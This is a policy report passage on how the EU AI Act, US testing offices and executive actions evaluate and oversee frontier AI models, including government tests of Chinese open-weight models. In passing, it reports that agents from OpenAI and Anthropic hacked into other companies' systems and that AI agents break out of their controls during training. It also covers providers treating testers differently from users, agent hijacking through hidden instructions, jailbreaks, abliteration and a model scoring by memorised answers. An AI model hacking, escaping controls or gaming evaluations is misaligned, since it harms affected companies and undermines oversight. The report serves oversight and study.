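About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, having refused to sign in July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

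No major Chinese developer has signed the Code either. Zhang found that they were also missing from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by August 2026. The only Chinese company Zhang names among them is the computer maker Lenovo. Staying out is legal, but under Article 53 a company that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. The French law firm UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission has promised such companies closer scrutiny. Chinese developers also take no part in the taskforce where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, which is a practical loss for joint work on evaluation.

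### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, as it did in late August 2026 when it wrote to more than 30 companies. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would work well against an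 online service, but for an open-weight model it would only stop official distribution, leaving existing copies in use.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details of evaluation. The European Commission must specify the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask to use the model through a programming interface, see the source code and weights, access the infrastructure that hosts the model, or inspect and change the system's internal state as it runs. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. That is far more access than most outside testers get under voluntary arrangements.

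The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Such logs could let a provider learn the secret test questions, or recognise the testers and treat them differently from ordinary users. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued that the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks depends on spelling out the forms of access.

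A request for the weights of a closed model could put a Chinese company in the same conflict with China's Data Security Law as a request for documents, and the company might also need an export licence.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, buy their services under EU procurement rules or draw directly on the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and this flexibility is probably necessary because many of the people able to test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one. Experts must also declare their interests and maintain adequate information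 security, and the provider can object to an appointment.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach, including a failure to give access to a model. €15 million is the higher limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The 7% maximum given in some news reports applies to prohibited AI practices, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows.

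Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission sees a breach on first examination, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU revised the Act just before these powers took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July and mostly concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, rather than the models inside them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes: many rules for high-risk systems will start only in 2027 or 2028, and new prohibitions target AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child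 sexual abuse material.

The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments to Articles 51, 52, 53, 92 or 101, which cover, in order, the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the notification procedure, the basic duties of general-purpose AI providers, the power to evaluate models and the level of fines.

The AI Office was already responsible for AI systems that a company built on its own GPAI model. It now also covers systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with some exceptions, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It will therefore supervise both Google's models and many Google products that use them. For these systems it has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections. Under the regulation, the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but the funding depends on budget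 negotiations.

In a change that comes close to recognition, the Commission can limit certain requirements for high-risk systems where another EU product law already gives equivalent protection, so manufacturers do not have to prove the same thing twice. Lawmakers created nothing similar for foreign rules on GPAI models.

### Openings for foreign evidence

Article 39, the Act's clearest provision on foreign testing, covers high-risk AI systems but not GPAI models. Under a US-EU agreement, an American laboratory could assess the AI in a medical device if it met the European requirements or ensured an equivalent level of compliance, but it could not certify the model the device runs on. The 2026 amendments further limit foreign testing by making the Commission responsible for pre-market assessments of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises.

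Article 78 is more promising because it allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. It supports exchanging information and reusing evidence but not recognition, because it does not cover accepting the other side's conclusions.

Under its wording, the US standards body may not count as a "regulatory authority" because it sets no binding rules for AI developers, whereas the CAC plainly does count. European officials might have to make their arrangement with another part of the American government, or ask developers to consent to the exchange, though they could still read published reports without doing either.

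A foreign institute would have its own reason for caution, because if the Commission used the institute's report to justify a fine, the provider would have a right to see the documents behind the case. The implementing regulation allows redactions and usually reserves the full versions for outside lawyers and experts. It also protects the internal documents of "other competent authorities", which might include foreign ones. But the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, so an institute that shared questions from a secret model evaluation on biological weapons could not be sure that the provider's advisers would never read them.

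Foreign evidence can influence the Commission at several points without any agreement. If a foreign report in a provider's file resolves the AI Office's questions about compliance, the office loses one of its two grounds for evaluating the model, but it can still evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk. A foreign test could also prompt the scientific panel to raise an alert, or help the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold. CAISI's findings on the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 are the kind of evidence that could support such a decision. Under the Act, a foreign test can therefore add to a provider's duties more easily than it can remove them.

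The Commission could also appoint foreign testers as experts for its own evaluations, since the implementing regulation has no nationality rule. An institute that has testing agreements with the major developers would have to explain those agreements. The evaluation would still be European, so the AI Office could rely on it fully.

Under Article 53, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, and Article 55 has a similar rule for systemic risk. If European standards bodies adopted the testing methods that the EU and the United States have already worked out in the international network, a developer could run one evaluation in California and have it count legally in the EU. This would need no treaty or change to the Act, but the standards bodies would have to work faster than they have so far. Their delays with standards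 for high-risk systems were one reason for the 2026 amendments.

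## The US standards body and its voluntary tests, 2023 to 2026

If Europe ever recognized an American evaluation, that evaluation would probably follow methods developed at NIST. But NIST's AI testing office cannot demand access to a model, set a pass mark or stop a release. It tests American frontier models with their developers' permission, and has worked this way under two presidents and through two changes of name.

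### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

For a little over a year, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required the largest American developers to report to the government if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe the training run, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their own red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

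The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, so the government could have learned about these clusters as well as the model. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about four weeks at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

But the order only required companies to report their test results. A company could report an alarming result and still release the model, so even in 2024 there was no American approval that a foreign regulator could have accepted.

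The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST at about the same time. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish test results.

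President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived, probably because its agreements did not depend on the reporting duty. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) implies that date. The office took its present name, CAISSI, between 29 September and 16 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page, first published in 2017. By 16 October the office was issuing guidance as CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

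### A mandate to resist foreign rules

Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break with the past. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The office kept its testing work but gained instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Both instructions remain on NIST's current page for the office, with "SI" in place of "AI".

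A partner abroad should therefore expect help with some things and resistance to others. The office has good reason to share testing methods, because spreading a method that began as an American draft through the international network helps it carry out the second instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* also describes a group within NIST's consortium of companies and researchers that writes "zero drafts", early texts of testing standards that it passes to private standards bodies. If European standards bodies took up such a text, American influence would grow.

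The office's interests differ from Europe's once a test has legal consequences. An American report that helped the Commission fine an American developer would arguably defeat the first instruction. The office could avoid this by sharing methods but not findings, or by sharing findings only about Chinese models.

### How a test works

The office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that they build on earlier partnerships, which the office had renegotiated to fit its new mandate. A test under these agreements goes roughly as follows:

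1. The company gives the office access to a model before release. It frequently supplies a version with reduced or removed safeguards.
2. The office's evaluators test abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Staff from other agencies may join them, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.
3. Experts from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on the national security risks of AI that the office convenes.
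4. The results inform the government about what the model can do, and the company can use them to improve it. Any improvement is voluntary.
5. The office may test the model again after release.

Removing the safeguards changes what a test measures. Suppose evaluators give a model 100 tasks that would help someone make a chemical weapon. The normal version refuses 80 of them and completes 12, while the version without safeguards completes 70. The first score describes the product customers will use, and the second indicates what someone might get from the model after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are asked to consider both the risk and the safeguards, so a European official would need both scores, clearly labelled.

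By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that only their developers and the government had used. This is substantial experience for a small office. However, the total includes tests done after release, and it does not show how thorough each evaluation was or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement that it and the office announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, a field the government chose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) adds that models usually answered a question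 even when they recognised that it might be dangerous.

Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train on it, which also stops a foreign regulator from checking the questions. In March 2026 the office began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods might one day let a European tester run private questions on an American model without either side seeing the other's confidential data.

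The international network's guidance leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. This is another gap in shared methods that may start to close. On 24 November 2026 the office published a draft on uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

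Uplift studies need agreed methods because they are expensive and their results are often uncertain. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 20 of another 100 complete it without, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. One government could read this as a warning and another as no clear effect. The two governments would at least need to agree beforehand on the task, the number of participants and the smallest uplift worth detecting.

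### Money, leadership and publication

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as having strong technical staff but little influence. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. But no company or federal agency has to act on its findings, and it had only a peripheral role in that summer's decisions about access to Anthropic's most capable models.

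Transformer put the US center's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the US figure at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. The two accounts are consistent if the Associated Press left out the loan, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

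Transformer also reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none by CAISI. This suggests that the British testers found more, but the evidence is imperfect because a developer can leave out American findings, and would have to if the work was classified.

The office's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the office's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings could be altered or buried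 for political reasons. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention.

In June 2026 the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August, and on 8 November the Associated Press still described publication as having stopped. However, the office's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it finished in July, is on NIST's website, so the halt either ended early for Chinese models or never covered them. The office has not visibly resumed publishing results for American frontier models. It has continued to publish guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, for handling AI agents that break out of their controls during training or testing.

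For a foreign regulator, selective publication is probably a bigger problem than the budget. A small office can do good work on a few models, and readers can judge that work from its report. But if the office publishes findings only about a rival's models, outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same methods and severity to American ones.

### The order of June 2026 and its secret framework

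On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design this route. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but NIST did not get a leading role.

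The order concerns models' hacking ability. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models score highly enough to become "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

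An earlier draft had a 90-day window. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter 30-day window a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations. He added that the 30 days were calendar days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes Sacks as expecting the framework to cover only models with a marked advance in hacking ability. Thirty calendar days include 20 to 22 working days, not allowing for holidays, so the full window is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The order only sets a maximum, so a developer could offer less time.

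The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not release it. Major developers were due to hear the details at a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model and had found the process "productive".

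The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE assess the standards, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would keep the final decision. This would make the process more reliable for American officials, but it would do little for a foreign regulator, who still could not see the threshold. It also would not resolve the concern about intelligence agencies that already keeps China and the United States from accepting each other's Common Criteria certificates.

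The order therefore moved the most sensitive testing away from CAISI, the agency with the most experience of working with foreign laboratories. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which it can most easily discuss with foreign partners. If the NSA's classified tests become the ones that matter for a model's release, CAISI may have less to offer those partners.

### The White House Accord

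Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president on 29 September 2026. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI behaves as its designers intended, and to try to keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but did not sign the accord.

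A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and set the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

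| What each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

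CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which describes the controls as a way to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. Monitoring alignment addresses the risk of loss of control, which the EU's Code also covers but CAISI's mandate does not name.

Hiring an auditor by the end of the year is a modest commitment. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies' pledges remain voluntary. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies may adopt different ones. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The Force's leaders come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and federal personnel management, not from NIST.

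European regulators could still use the audits. If an auditor has the right expertise and independence, a company could submit the report as external evidence under the Code of Practice. The Commission could also demand the report under Article 91 of the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the Code but signed the Accord, so a commitment made in the United States might produce evidence about Meta's models that the AI Office would otherwise have to gather itself. Companies may therefore want a narrow audit or a report that stays in the United States.

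### What Congress might change

Several proposals would give the American tests a firmer legal basis. The most modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would write the office's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. This change would protect the office from sudden removal by an administration but would not make its findings binding.

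The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for the office and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The office would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The licensing resembles the way governments designate laboratories under mutual recognition agreements, so a European authority might find it familiar. The draft stalled because it would also have overridden more state law than most Democrats would accept.

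By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The new regulator might absorb CAISSI or use its tests. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

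A foreign regulator would want such a law to provide a published standard and a legal finding that a particular model meets it. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide at most the second. A decision to block a model would be a legal finding, and the AI Office could use the evidence behind it. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the lack of a block would not show that a model had met one, and European officials could infer very little from it.

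Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest, because it would require approval before an advanced model's release. Like an aircraft certificate, each approval would be a finding about a named model, which another authority could in principle accept. Its value abroad would depend on whether the regulator published its criteria and enough of its reasoning for foreign authorities to assess it. If an approval relied on a classified benchmark, it would be legally valid, but the EU could not assess it.

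The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could produce the best evidence of the three. Evaluators could watch a model develop rather than test it in a few weeks before release. But access alone would not certify a model, and a regulator that learned more from inside a company might also have to keep more secret. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, so developers might resist sending the evaluators' records abroad, where a claimant could find them. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

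### Is a voluntary tester easier to work with?

There is a good case that CAISI's lack of regulatory power is an advantage. A developer can be frank with an office that cannot fine it, and may hand over a model without safeguards that it would hesitate to show a regulator. The office can also change its methods quickly because it doesn't have to amend rules or defend past decisions in court. The failures of the 1998 agreement came partly from agencies like OSHA and the FDA, which did not want to share their legal powers over products. CAISI has no such powers to protect. Its record supports the argument, since it ran a joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute and its draft on automated testing became a basis for the network's guidance.

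But the same lack of power means that CAISI does not issue findings that a model meets a requirement, so a foreign partner has none to recognise. Companies can also decline a test or end an agreement, so a foreign regulator that relied on American testing could lose its evidence on a model without any change in the law. The Congressional Research Service warns that under the June order, too, a major developer might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find a danger.

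Both arguments are right about different degrees of cooperation. An office whose tests are voluntary can exchange information, share methods, take part in joint tests and write reports that others reuse. It could even test against European requirements, as American laboratories do for telephones, if the US and the EU agreed and developers consented. CAISI would then have to help enforce a European law that its mandate gives it reason to oppose, though AI models would not need a federal licence.

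In the near term, reusing evidence is the more realistic aim, and the main obstacle is secrecy. The AI Office can give weight to a sound report from a body without legal authority, but no new public reports on American models have appeared since June 2026.

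## US government tests of Chinese models, 2025 and 2026

The American office has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, issuing six between September 2025 and September 2026, two each on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In late November the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of publications was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Testing without the developer's consent

All six assessments concern models that their developers had released with open weights or were about to. The test of GLM-5.2 shows how a government can evaluate such a model without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It also used the settings Z.ai recommends. To check that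 neither the compression nor a faulty set-up had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced two of the company's published benchmark results. Z.ai could not refuse the test, see the questions or change the model partway through.

Other governments can test the same weights. Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found the model more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. CAISI and UK AISI had no recognition agreement, but their results were similar. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the four-month-old Opus 4.6, which is at the lower end of UK AISI's range.

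### What the assessments found

Hacking is the only subject that all six assessments cover. Some also measure agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent follows them. The table gives the main results of the first five.

| Model and publication date | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
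| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | A comparable US model cost 35% less | 12 times as likely as US models to obey the attacker | Answered 94% after a jailbreak, against 8% for US models | Four times as many as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 40.0% on the Cybench hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
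| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Not reported | No public attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the tasks that involved building an attack | Not reported |
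| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% on the ExploitBench hacking test, against an average of 76% for leading US models | Not reported | Not reported | Attempted the hacking tasks | Not reported |

The first assessment was the broadest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The US lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. The figures for hijacking and jailbreaks come from R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

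Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek models repeated 5% of the political narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. The difference looks larger as a ratio than in percentage points. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the scores in the two assessments are not comparable. Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, but much less so in English and hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that uses Kimi only in English would therefore rarely encounter the censorship.

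The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks and combined them through item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and estimates both from which models solved which tasks. On the scale that CAISI used for its results, the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

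DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time (δ = 800), GPT-5.5 should succeed with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−460/400)), or about 93%. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old, hence the eight-month lag.

The gap between the models varied widely by subject, which a single lag figure doesn't show. DeepSeek was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it solved only 32% of the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the reported lag, and counting only hacking would probably have lengthened it.

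GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

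UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the results are stronger evidence of a danger to small and poorly protected companies than to a well-run bank.

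CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the researchers' own tests for Anthropic, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their usual protections. Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but anyone with the weights can try to repeat the GLM-5.3 tests.

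### What the weights do not reveal

Without the training data, a tester cannot easily tell whether a model has solved a problem or remembered the answer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 used memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A high score on public hacking tasks may therefore exaggerate what the model could do against software it has never seen. However, memorised attacks still work on systems that nobody has updated.

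The weights also exclude the protections that a company adds to its own service. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai said it had systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work. It also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 assessment that tests through a company's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

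When CAISI tested safeguards in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get and the Chinese models without any extra filters, as they would run on a user's own computer. This comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can obtain, but a poor test of which company takes more care, because Z.ai's customers may have protections that CAISI never examined.

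Even the downloaded model can become more dangerous than the version CAISI tested, because users can alter its weights to remove its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. CAISI left the refusals in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

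A government can download only what a developer has released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only by 27 July, so the joint test came too early to use them. The institutes ran a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. UK AISI put off its own fuller test until the weights were out. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai likewise held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for safety checks, and that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, called this a first for a Chinese laboratory. The delay is good practice, but it also means foreign testers get the weights later. If Beijing adopts the export controls it proposed in October, foreign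 testers might not get the weights of the strongest models at all.

### Disputes over method

CAISI's 2025 claim that DeepSeek costs more is based on a comparison with GPT-5-mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out, and not with the expensive American models that beat DeepSeek on capability. Critics could object that CAISI chose a convenient rival. A reasonable answer is that a buyer who needs DeepSeek's level of performance would look for the cheapest model that provides it.

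CAISI explained its choice of comparison model more fully in 2026. It excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule favours the American side because it removes the expensive models before the comparison. DeepSeek was still cheaper on most benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

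The spread is wide because the models' relative cost depends on the type of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input it had already stored and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. A job that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 50,000 costs $0.35 with DeepSeek and $0.30 with GPT-5.4 mini. A long agent job with the same new input and output that also rereads 10 million stored tokens costs $0.49 with DeepSeek and $1.05 with GPT-5.4 mini.

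A second dispute concerns tasks that CAISI keeps private. V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, but only an eight-month-old one on CAISI's. Part of the difference comes from PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but DeepSeek cannot check the questions. CAISI argues that developers cannot train on secret questions, and that it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. Secrecy also cannot explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public.

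Others question the trend CAISI draws from its scores. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the office probably has a political agenda. It contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed fairly constant. CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different benchmarks, so neither result refutes the other. CAISI's later findings on GLM-5.2 implied a shorter lag than it had found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An office determined to show China falling behind would have had reason to play those findings down.

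The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to check. The institutes did not name the American models in the comparison (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), and they had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so outsiders cannot repeat the American half of the test. The simulated attack also had a limit of 100 million tokens, which may have hurt a model that uses more tokens to reason. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment that NIST released on 17 July but 24% in the joint one six days later, perhaps because the set-ups differed.

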